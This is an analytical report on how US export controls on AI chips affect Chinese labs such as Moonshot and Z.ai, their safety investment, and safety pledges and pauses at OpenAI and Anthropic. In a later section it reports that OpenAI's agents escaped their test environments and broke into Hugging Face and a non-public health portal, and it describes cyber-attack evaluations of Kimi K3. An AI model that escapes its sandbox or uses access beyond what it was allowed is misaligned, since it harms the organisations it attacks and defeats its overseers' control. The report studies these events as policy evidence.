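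Data centres that share work and copy data as a single system count as one, so an operator might keep its Chinese customers on separate equipment, an option Morrison Foerster suggests considering. The firm also says that some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects are contestable. An operator that thought it was renting legally might hesitate to apply, since applying would reveal its past business to officials.

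The terms could also change, because BIS issued an interim final rule, which applies while the agency collects comments. The comment period ends on 19 January, 29 days before the deadline for existing services, so operators will probably have to apply without knowing whether BIS will move the threshold.

It is also hard to tell whose views will matter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen another agency write a BIS rule.

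Labs had more warning of the rule than its four days of formal notice suggest. The House had passed a bill on remote access in January, and the H200 rule published in the Federal Register that month required applicants to list remote users from China and several other countries. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that officials might share a plan with industry as early as September, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* later reported that the rule was nearly ready. A lab that read the news could have expected tighter limits on renting, but could not have known that the limit would be 760 H200s or that the rule would apply to existing services within 90 days.

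### Renting leaves nothing to stockpile

A lab that owns chips keeps them when the rules change, but a lab that rents loses its chips when its access ends, and it can't save unused hours for later. High-Flyer owned its A100s, so they kept working after October 2022, and DeepSeek was able to start with them.

A longer contract offers little protection. A lab might have signed a three-year lease in October 2026 for more chips than the threshold allows, but if the operator can't get a licence by 17 February, it must end the service or, in BIS's words, "face future export restrictions". Few operators would give up Nvidia's next chips to keep one tenant. The lab can therefore plan only as far ahead as the end of its contract or the licence deadline, whichever comes first.

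A renter can store a finished model but not computing time. Suppose a lab rents 10,000 chips and plans a training run of 30 million chip-hours, which would take 125 days. In the 90 days before the deadline, it can use only 21.6 million chip-hours. It could train a smaller model, or move the unfinished one to Chinese chips and rewrite its software. If it also uses the rented chips for safety tests, each day of testing leaves one less day for training. The deadline gives a renter a reason to rush that an owner doesn't have. There is no direct evidence that Moonshot or Z.ai has cut testing for this reason.

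Renting has an advantage under unstable rules because the data-centre operator takes most of the loss on the hardware. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans for related projects. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries.

The halt in shipments follows from the rule, because new chips for those countries now need a licence. The sales and frozen loans go further than the rule requires, since operators could have kept serving existing customers until February and applied for licences in the meantime. American suppliers likewise dropped Chinese customers whom no control covered. Uncertainty about licences may be reducing the supply of rented chips before the rule requires it, although operators that are sure BIS will refuse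 would do the same.

AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Nanos and colleagues work, counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a report that Asian data centres are looking for American customers instead. The rent for an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. At the lower price, $12.58 billion would rent about 200,000 B300s for a year. Moonshot and Z.ai would account for only part of the $12.58 billion, since the larger Chinese companies also rent abroad.

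### Z.ai's accounts and the Entity List

The US government had put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025, saying that its research helped to modernise China's armed forces. Z.ai disputed this and said the designation would have no substantial effect on its business. That was plausible for chips, because Chinese companies already needed licences for the best ones and the rules still didn't cover renting them. Over the next 17 months Z.ai released at least five versions of GLM and published the weights of each.

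Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and named its Entity List designation as a risk in its prospectus. It reported spending about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, seven times its revenue of 312 million yuan, and another 1.6 billion in the first half of 2025, just after the designation. The 2025 figure is an annual rate about 45% higher than in 2024, but spending had already quadrupled in 2024, so the rise isn't evidence that Z.ai was responding to the US government.

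Z.ai spent roughly 70% of its research money in early 2025 on computing services. This makes it very different from Huawei, which could keep its engineers working on new designs after it lost its suppliers. If Z.ai lost half its computing services and couldn't replace them, its research spending would fall by about 35%, even if it wanted to do as much research as before. If the price of the remaining half then doubled, its spending would stay the same while it ran half as many experiments. Its accounts will therefore be a poor measure of how the rule has affected its research, unless it also reports how much compute it used.

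Z.ai has some experience with Chinese hardware. In January 2026 it released an image model that it said was trained entirely on Huawei chips, but its next flagship language model is far larger. Z.ai's Entity List designation may also become a bigger obstacle to renting data centre capacity overseas. The Business Times links to a report that Malaysia will put its data centres on alert over US-blacklisted companies, presumably including Z.ai.

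### Two schedules, both from unnamed sources

Almost all public information about the labs' schedules comes from The Business Times, which cites unnamed people familiar with the matter.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The six-month interval fits its record, since it released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and K2.5 in January 2026, and government institutes were testing K3 by July 2026. If release times depended only on computing power, a doubling of the interval would imply that Moonshot gets about half of its computing power from abroad.

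This forecast is conditional, and Moonshot had not yet missed a release date. On its usual schedule, its next major model would be due around January 2027, before existing services need licences. The longer interval between models might therefore not appear until the model after that. Moonshot could also avoid some of the delay if its suppliers get licences.

Two people said Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but it missed that date. One of them said Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the new rule could delay the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

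The rule can't explain much of the first delay. It took effect on 19 November, when a model due that month should have been almost finished. The source who discussed the cause blamed the delay partly on American labs' growing success at preventing distillation of their models. The delay attributed to the rule is a possible slip from December into 2027, which hasn't happened yet.

Because the sources are anonymous, it is hard to tell whether they had a reason to blame Washington. The account of GLM-5.5 is somewhat more believable because a late flagship is embarrassing for a listed company, and the source didn't blame the chip rule for the whole delay. Tencent's president has also said publicly that the new limits might delay Tencent's next model.

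Distillation and compute are also partly substitutes, so adding up their separate effects would be misleading. Suppose a lab needs a million correct solutions to hard problems as training data. If an American model solves 80% of them, the lab needs 1.25 million attempts. If the lab has to use its own model, which solves only 20%, it needs 5 million attempts, all run on its own chips. Better defences against distillation therefore increase the lab's need for compute while the rule reduces its supply. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers as facing both pressures at once.

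### Slower releases and safety

A lab that releases models less often because it has too few chips may still be racing just as hard. Nothing in the accounts of Moonshot or Z.ai suggests that either lab chose to slow down.

The extra months also don't automatically provide more compute for safety. If a lab has 100 units of compute a month, uses 5% for safety and releases a model every six months, it uses 30 units on safety for each model. If it loses half its compute and takes a year per model instead, it still uses 30. Its safety researchers get twice as long to study earlier models and plan tests, which could help if the lab has such researchers and lets them delay a release. But the delay could also add to the pressure to release, as at Tencent.

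If American companies rent the chips that Chinese labs have to give up, American development could speed up while Chinese development slows. A larger American lead could also make the leading labs feel safer about waiting, as some of the economic models predict. It is too early to see either effect.

Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, while GLM-5.5 was late. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets the model match ones with 2 to 3 trillion. Building on an existing model usually takes much less compute than training a new one, so GLM-5.4 looks like the kind of smaller, earlier release that a chip shortage might encourage.

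But the release came four days after the rule took effect. Z.ai must have done nearly all the work before then, perhaps because it expected tighter limits, or because it knew GLM-5.5 would be late and wanted something to sell. A more efficient model would also have been worth making even if there had been no controls.

The rule makes smaller models more attractive from now on. If each parameter takes one byte, GLM-5.4 needs 750 gigabytes of memory and fits on one server with eight H200s. A model with 3 trillion parameters needs three such servers. With 760 H200s, a lab could run 95 copies of GLM-5.4 but only 31 of the larger model.

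It could also run more copies at other sites, as long as the sites weren't linked, because each copy can answer users on its own. Training is much harder to split up this way, which may be why SemiAnalysis, according to AIAIAI.FYI, thinks Chinese labs could move their training to China and keep running finished models overseas.

### Have the labs stopped publishing weights?

There is no evidence so far that either lab has changed its practice of publishing weights. Before the rule, Moonshot had published the weights of K2, K2.5 and K3, and Z.ai had published those of its main GLM models during its year and a half on the Entity List. By 5 December the rule had been in force for 16 days. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in that time, but it had probably decided whether to publish the model's weights before BIS issued the rule.

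The rule gives both labs another reason to publish their model weights. If Moonshot rents 1,000 H200s in Germany to serve its customers, the data centre operator needs a licence. But a German company that downloads Kimi and runs it on the same chips for its own customers is not obviously providing computing power to Moonshot. Its position is less certain if it pays Moonshot a share of its revenue, because BIS's control also covers computing power provided indirectly or "for" a Chinese company.

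However, publishing a model brings in less money than selling access to it, and a lab that spends several times its revenue on research may decide it can't afford to give away its best model. GLM-5.5 will be a better test than GLM-5.4, because Z.ai will have had time to consider the rule before deciding whether to publish the model.

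## Safety work at Chinese labs under chip shortage

Z.ai says its Safety Center has more than ten technical staff. This is one of very few public figures for safety investment at any Chinese lab. It comes from a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades leading AI companies about twice a year. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey. The index leaves out Moonshot, Tencent and the Shanghai lab MiniMax, so much of the evidence on those three comes from outsiders who tested their models.

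### How the index scores labs

For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence the institute collected up to 3 June. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for AI that might escape human control), governance, and information sharing. Each expert graded the domains closest to their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator.

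The institute converts the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domains. A company with a C (2.0) in one domain and an F in the other five would score 0.33. Anthropic scored highest, at 2.66.

The grades rely mostly on public evidence, so a lab that tests its models carefully but publishes nothing can get the same grade as one that doesn't test them. The institute acknowledges this problem.

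Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. This probably matters less for comparisons among the weaker labs, because such views should count most in the existential safety domain, where the three Chinese labs, xAI, Meta and Mistral all got an F.

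Mistral objected that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. The objection is reasonable for grades on safeguards, but the developer of an open model can still test it for dangerous abilities before release and publish the results.

### What the Chinese labs disclose

Z.ai told the institute that it monitors how its staff use its models, had held an emergency drill within the past year, and could return all users to an older model within 12 hours. Nobody outside the company has checked these answers. Z.ai said its Safety Center works on immediate product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), rather than on research into future dangers.

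Alibaba has one safety team for its Qwen models and another in its security department. Reviewers praised Alibaba for being more open than its peers about signs of misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). They found little to assess at DeepSeek.

None of the three has published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities a company will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. At least 12 companies worldwide had one by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

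The three labs have instead signed a set of voluntary Chinese commitments. China Daily reports 17 signatories, who agree to prepare for security incidents and to explain what their models can and can't do. One of the index's reviewers dismissed the commitments as "generic".

The institute found no published tests of whether DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or attack a computer system. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on a hacking benchmark, but presented the score as a measure of skill, not risk.

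Chinese organisations outside the labs do some of this testing. CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, released results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium. The other two were presumably high. CAICT kept most of the detailed results anonymous, so outsiders can't use them to track a lab over time.

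Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, runs a platform that publishes risk scores for named models. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* covers a year of the platform's results. Risk scores for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models in hacking, biology and chemistry rose and then fell, while Tencent's Hunyuan models' score in biology rose steeply. All these companies faced chip controls, so the controls alone can't explain why their scores moved in different directions.

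Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported in August 2026 that risk scores had risen severalfold. A model can become riskier by becoming more capable, so the increase does not necessarily mean that labs had cut safety work.

### Before and after the chip shocks

The Future of Life Institute's count of papers on preventing extreme risks is the best data series that starts before the H20 ban of April 2025. The table shows it alongside the index scores, with three labs outside China for comparison. The December scores come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which did not grade Mistral.

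| Lab | Access to advanced chips | Papers in 2024 | Papers in 2025 | Papers, January–May 2026 | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Limited by US controls | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | Limited by US controls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Z.ai | Limited by US controls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | Ample | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Meta | Ample | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
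| Mistral | No comparable US ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | — | 0.33 |

By this count, publication at the Chinese labs stayed flat at or near zero after April 2025. The numbers are too small to rule out an effect from the H20 ban. If the ban had halved Alibaba's safety research, the result might have been one paper fewer, which could also happen by chance. Meta's output fell from five papers to one in 2025 although it had plenty of chips, and the same fall at a Chinese lab would have looked like a result of the ban.

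The count also leaves out safety tests that labs report alongside their models, which at least one lab expanded. DeepSeek's R1 paper, as published in *Nature* in September 2025, included tests of harmful answers and jailbreaks that the January version lacked. Peer review is a more likely reason for the added tests than anything related to chips.

The fall in the three Chinese labs' index scores is weak evidence that the chip shortage crowded out safety work, because both editions of the index came after the H20 ban and before the rule on overseas data centres. The US loosened its rules on chip sales between the two editions. If the leaked transcript of Liang Wenfeng's investor meeting is right, DeepSeek's computing power more than doubled in the spring of 2026, yet its score fell by more than half. The score of xAI, a US lab, fell by almost as much.

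Much of the Chinese labs' decline came in risk assessment, where all three dropped to an F, and in governance, which includes measures such as whistleblower protection that don't require chips. The two editions also aren't fully comparable, because the institute added two indicators and a reviewer.

By its own account, Z.ai made some progress on planning during the shortage. In December 2025 it was still developing a plan for extreme risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). By the next survey it said it had an internal strategy, though it had not published one.

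In September 2026, Concordia's newsletter reported that Z.ai was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages. A lab may stage a release to look for problems before everyone has access, which would count as safety investment, or because it has too few chips to serve all its users at once.

There is too little evidence to tell whether the November 2026 rule affected safety work at Chinese labs. The index's evidence ends more than five months before the rule took effect, and a paper published since then would reflect earlier decisions about staff and compute.

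### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a joint test of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

In one test, the model had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. The evaluators gave the model a way into the network and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

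The other test, ExploitBench, used 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The model was given each flaw and had to turn it into a working attack. It earned credit for intermediate steps, such as crashing the program, and the final step was to run arbitrary code on the target.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
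| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | — | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | — |
| Flaws that let the model run any code, out of 41 | — | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 was clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2, previously the best open model, but still far behind the best closed models. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The evaluators could run only a few of their usual tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model.

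Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting either kind of attack, but the American models ran with theirs switched off, so the results don't show whose safeguards are better.

Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Stronger refusals would then have helped less, because users who have the weights can train the model not to refuse. Leaving hacking tasks out of training, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5, would have been a more lasting precaution.

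Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot warned users that Kimi K3 might make unexpected decisions when instructions were unclear, and advised them to set explicit limits. This disclosure is useful, but it leaves users to take the precautions.

The assessment shows that Moonshot could have found a problem by running a test before release, but a single assessment can't show whether its safeguards became weaker as chips became scarcer. UK AISI has also tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so foreign governments now do some of the testing that the index found missing from Chinese labs' publications.

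### Would more chips mean more safety work?

In theory, a chip shortage could plausibly crowd out safety work. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, labs buy less compute for both safety and performance when it becomes more expensive. But several of the safety measures missing at Chinese labs need little or no compute.

Writing a safety framework needs no chips, and testing a finished model is cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65 with the best public models of early 2026. Building the simulated network takes experts much longer than running an attempt, but it doesn't require scarce chips.

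OpenAI's automated search for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards took far more computing, but if Liang's figures are right, DeepSeek's chips in May 2026 could have done the same amount in about 12 hours. A test of that size would use a noticeable share of DeepSeek's computing, but that is hardly a reason to run no tests.

A shortage could do more harm to research that requires training many models, for example to find out what makes a model deceptive, because each experiment uses chips that the lab could use to improve its next product. A shortage could also make safety researchers harder to hire. The harm should show up in papers on extreme risks, but DeepSeek and Z.ai had none even in 2024, before the H20 ban. The wider controls of 2022 might have discouraged such work from the start, although xAI and Mistral, which those controls did not target, had no such papers either.

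The labs' own explanations give the claim little support. Liang and Tencent's president have said that a lack of chips holds back their models, but neither mentioned safety work. When the Future of Life Institute asked Z.ai why it had not published its plan for keeping advanced AI under control, Z.ai answered that the field was changing fast and that solutions were still uncertain. A company might prefer that answer to admitting that safety was a low priority, but Z.ai did not cite a chip shortage, which would have been an easy excuse.

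xAI is the clearest case of a lab with ample chips and little safety work. The index's reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, and it has published no papers on extreme risks by the institute's count. Having chips is therefore not enough. It may still help, since the three highest-scoring companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are all well supplied. They are also richer than most of the others and have worked on safety for longer.

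### Other reasons for the gap

Chinese law gives labs a strong reason to spend their safety budgets on compliance rather than on extreme risks. Companies that offer AI models to the public must register their algorithms, pass a security assessment before launch, label AI-generated material and make their models refuse forbidden requests, including political ones. Penalties run up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service. No binding national rule covers extreme risks or sets tests for them.

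Suppose a lab has ten safety engineers and needs eight of them to comply with the content rules. That leaves two for other safety work, and doubling the lab's chips would not change that number.

Western labs face different legal pressure. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and the European Union has its own requirements. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated their frameworks as deadlines approached. This pressure helps explain why even xAI has published a framework and reported some tests for dangerous abilities, while DeepSeek, with a similar overall score, has done neither. But Mistral has no framework even though it is based in the European Union.

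The companies' youth is a weaker explanation. DeepSeek, Moonshot, xAI and Mistral were all founded in 2023, and a company still building its first products may not have set up a safety department yet. But Alibaba is much older and richer, and its score is about the same as Z.ai's.

Beliefs about extreme risk probably matter more, though they are hard to measure. Reviewers described Mistral as the company most dismissive of these risks. At DeepSeek, the subject never came up in Liang's long meeting with investors. If a founder isn't worried about a danger and investors don't ask about it, the lab is unlikely to use spare chips to prevent it.

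Public pressure may be weaker in China as well. American labs face critical journalists, campaign groups that grade them, and lawsuits over harm to users. The institute also suggests that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary promises because they expect the government to set the standards, and that they often follow draft rules before those become binding.

Those drafts are starting to cover extreme risks. A draft standard from Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological and chemical weapons among the dangerous abilities of large models, but it requires detailed tests only for cyberattacks. In September 2026, Concordia's newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had warned about loss of control and AI-assisted biological threats, and that a standards committee had issued a new version of the national AI safety framework. If Chinese labs begin to publish tests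 for these dangers while still short of chips, a lack of official demand will seem a better explanation for the gap than a lack of compute.

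## Safety staff, compute and pledges at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic can buy Nvidia's best chips for their American data centres without an export licence, so export controls can't have left them short of compute. Both have nonetheless changed their safety teams and promises several times since 2023. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that chip controls indirectly help American labs to be careful, because they can slow down without being overtaken if Chinese labs are far enough behind.

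### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", to use over four years. OpenAI said it was doing this because such systems might arrive within the decade and existing methods would not control them. It did not mention chip rules, China or other labs.

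The 20% pledge covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's total compute later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total.

In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other groups. OpenAI presented this as a way to spread safety work across its research. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never came close to giving it 20%.

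Leike joined a competitor, Anthropic, later that month, but Fortune's sources described the same shortage. Internal politics may also have hurt the team, since Sutskever had voted in November 2023 to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

AI chips were scarce everywhere in those years. Export controls didn't cause that scarcity in the United States and, if anything, left more chips for American buyers. OpenAI decided which of its teams went without compute, so a larger supply for the company would not necessarily have meant more for safety.

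### Smaller teams and a competition clause

OpenAI closed two more teams that did related work. Its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were ready for very capable AI, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, left to work more independently. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its small Mission Alignment team and called this a routine reorganisation. Neither closure shows that OpenAI did less safety work overall, because people can do the same job in another team. By June 2026 the company said it was putting more compute into safety than ever.

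In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out what safeguards a dangerous model needs before release. Under the new version, OpenAI might "adjust" its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to check first that the overall risk had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly.

The clause doesn't specify whether the other developer would be American or Chinese. A month before the clause appeared, OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). But that warning came in a lobbying document, and an American rival could trigger the clause just as easily.

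### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures weren't ready for them. Anthropic gave up that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also pointed to the lack of federal safety rules that would bind everyone.

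Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider delaying development only if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic's decision came about six weeks after the US government made Nvidia's H200 easier to export to China. That timing fits the idea that looser controls make American labs feel less secure. However, Amodei had publicly attacked the export change that January, so Anthropic had reason to blame it if it had mattered. Kaplan instead blamed competitors in general, and Anthropic's closest competitors were American.

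### OpenAI stops training twice

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came after its AI agents escaped from their test environments over the summer and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists other targets, including a non-public portal for Australian health statistics, and reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents.

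On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. It also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It cancelled a model release that autumn.

OpenAI used the time to change how it trains models and gives people access to them. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI also requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before the public can.

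These are substantial safety measures, and OpenAI accepted weeks of delay to put them in place while Anthropic was close behind or ahead. OpenAI attributed the delay to the incidents, not to a comfortable lead over China. Parrack calls the pauses "forced" and estimates that the pauses, failed training runs and cancelled release together set OpenAI back by weeks to months. On this view, a steadier pace might be no slower overall, because a lab that avoids accidents doesn't have to stop to deal with them.

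### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a passage quoted in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the delay would last at least six weeks and give the company time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He added that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay.

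Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 employees were also moving to safety work. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, understood that many were coming from capability research. If so, this was a clearer shift towards safety than Anthropic's expansion of its safeguards staff before the Fable 5 launch, when it didn't say which teams had lost people.

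Another commenter wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was using the gap to refine them, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out. But hundreds of employees would know if the announcement were false, and a misleading claim could create legal trouble for a company about to go public.

The table shows which reasons the companies gave for each change.

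| Change | Chip policy | China | Rival labs | Commercial pressure | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI promises 20% of its compute, July 2023 | No | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI ends Superalignment, May 2024 | No | No | No | Leike did, OpenAI didn't | No |
| OpenAI adds its competition clause, April 2025 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI disbands Mission Alignment, February 2026 | No | No | No | No | No |
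| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI pauses training, August and September 2026 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | No | Only as a reason why delay is costly | Only as a reason why delay is costly | No | Denied |

Companies are more willing to blame rivals than their own need for revenue, so the nearly empty column for commercial pressure is weak evidence that such pressure had little effect. The empty column for chip policy is better evidence that the policy had little effect, because Anthropic campaigns for tighter chip controls and could have supported its case with an example of loose controls making it less careful.

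### What "two to three days" measures

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project estimated that it would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, the median across its model's simulated futures (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

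The estimate is small because Anthropic has delayed one training run, not its research. Its staff can still refine existing models, test new algorithms and use the best current model for help. If the new model would make research 6% faster, getting it six weeks late would set Anthropic back by 6% of 42 days' progress, or about two and a half days. The forecasters' model is more complicated, and Lifland thinks it slightly underestimates the delay.

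Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. Lifland estimates that if this wait applied throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The 14-day wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay because it repeats with every new model.

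None of these figures measures how much safer the models would be. Six weeks of security work could prevent the theft of a model, which might matter far more than two extra days. The figures also don't measure Anthropic's commercial cost, since customers may wait six weeks longer for a product even if research hardly slows.

Critics have reason to want more than a 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to driving towards a cliff in fog at 85 km/h instead of 90. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit, proposes putting off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

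### How a lead could make room for caution

Amodei has argued for chip controls in several essays. In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model, he argued that the controls would determine whether China could get the millions of chips it would need to match the best American models. That April, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he connected the controls to safety, writing that they could create a "security buffer" and that democracies with a clear lead could "spend" part of it on learning how their models work before building more powerful ones.

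Amodei (2026) made his argument more urgently in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about summer 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, having democracies agree to limit the speed of AI development, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

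Competition with China limits the second step. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) summarises Amodei's position: democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over Chinese projects. If American labs are nine months ahead, they can slow down by six months and keep a three-month lead, but they fall behind if they slow down by twelve.

Chip controls are meant to extend that lead. Speaking for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor under American control that could let China catch up. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimated that tighter chip controls, combined with action against distillation, might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It warned that in a close race, labs would release models faster and test them less, and governments would hesitate to regulate.

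Even if these numbers are right, they leave little margin. Amodei thinks an extra "year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. That is the entire lead Anthropic hopes to secure, and well over the 6 to 12 months he gives as the usual maximum lead today. Lifland thinks many years are needed and only an international agreement could provide them.

Parrack avoids this problem by measuring the lead in compute instead of months. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Since research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, this advantage might make the American lab's research 1.9 times as fast. If the two labs were equally good at research, the American lab could match its rival's speed with 1/3.5, or 29%, of its compute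 and use the other 71% for customers, safety and security.

Parrack's version is more promising because an advantage in compute lasts as long as the lab has more chips, while a lead measured in months is gone once the lab has used it. Parrack's version also depends more directly on export controls.

Chip controls can't preserve a lead over China if China can steal a model's weights or copy its abilities through distillation. Slowing down helps because it gives labs time to improve their security, which was one of Anthropic's stated reasons for delaying its training run.

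### A lead that may vanish

Frequent policy reversals weaken the argument because a lab has to decide how much to slow down without knowing how long its lead will last.

If stable controls kept Chinese labs seven months behind, an American lab could commit to a five-month programme of safety research and still be two months ahead. If the rules kept changing, the lead might instead be either 12 months or 2, with equal odds. The average would still be seven, but a lab determined not to fall behind could commit to less than two months of safety research, because it couldn't count on the longer lead.

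The same problem affects Parrack's calculation. If a change in the rules let the Chinese lab double its compute, the American lab's advantage would fall from 3.5 times to 1.75, and it would need 57% of its compute to keep up instead of 29%. If it had already promised the other 71% to safety and customers, it would have to take back 28 percentage points, and safety's share would be easy to cut.

Two things soften this. After China buys chips, a lab has to install them and train on them for months before it has a better model, so an American lab that had slowed down would notice and could speed up again. An American lab can also slow down in short steps, as Anthropic has done by delaying one training run for "at least" six weeks.

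Policy reversals should therefore damage long commitments most, such as a promise to stop at a certain level of danger or a research programme that takes years. Anthropic gave up that kind of promise in 2026 while making shorter ones. This fits the argument, but competition between American labs would have had the same effect.

A reversal in export policy may hardly change the American lead. Beijing let in only a small share of the H200 chips that Washington had approved, so an American lab that sped up in response to the approvals would have been reacting to chips that mostly never arrived.

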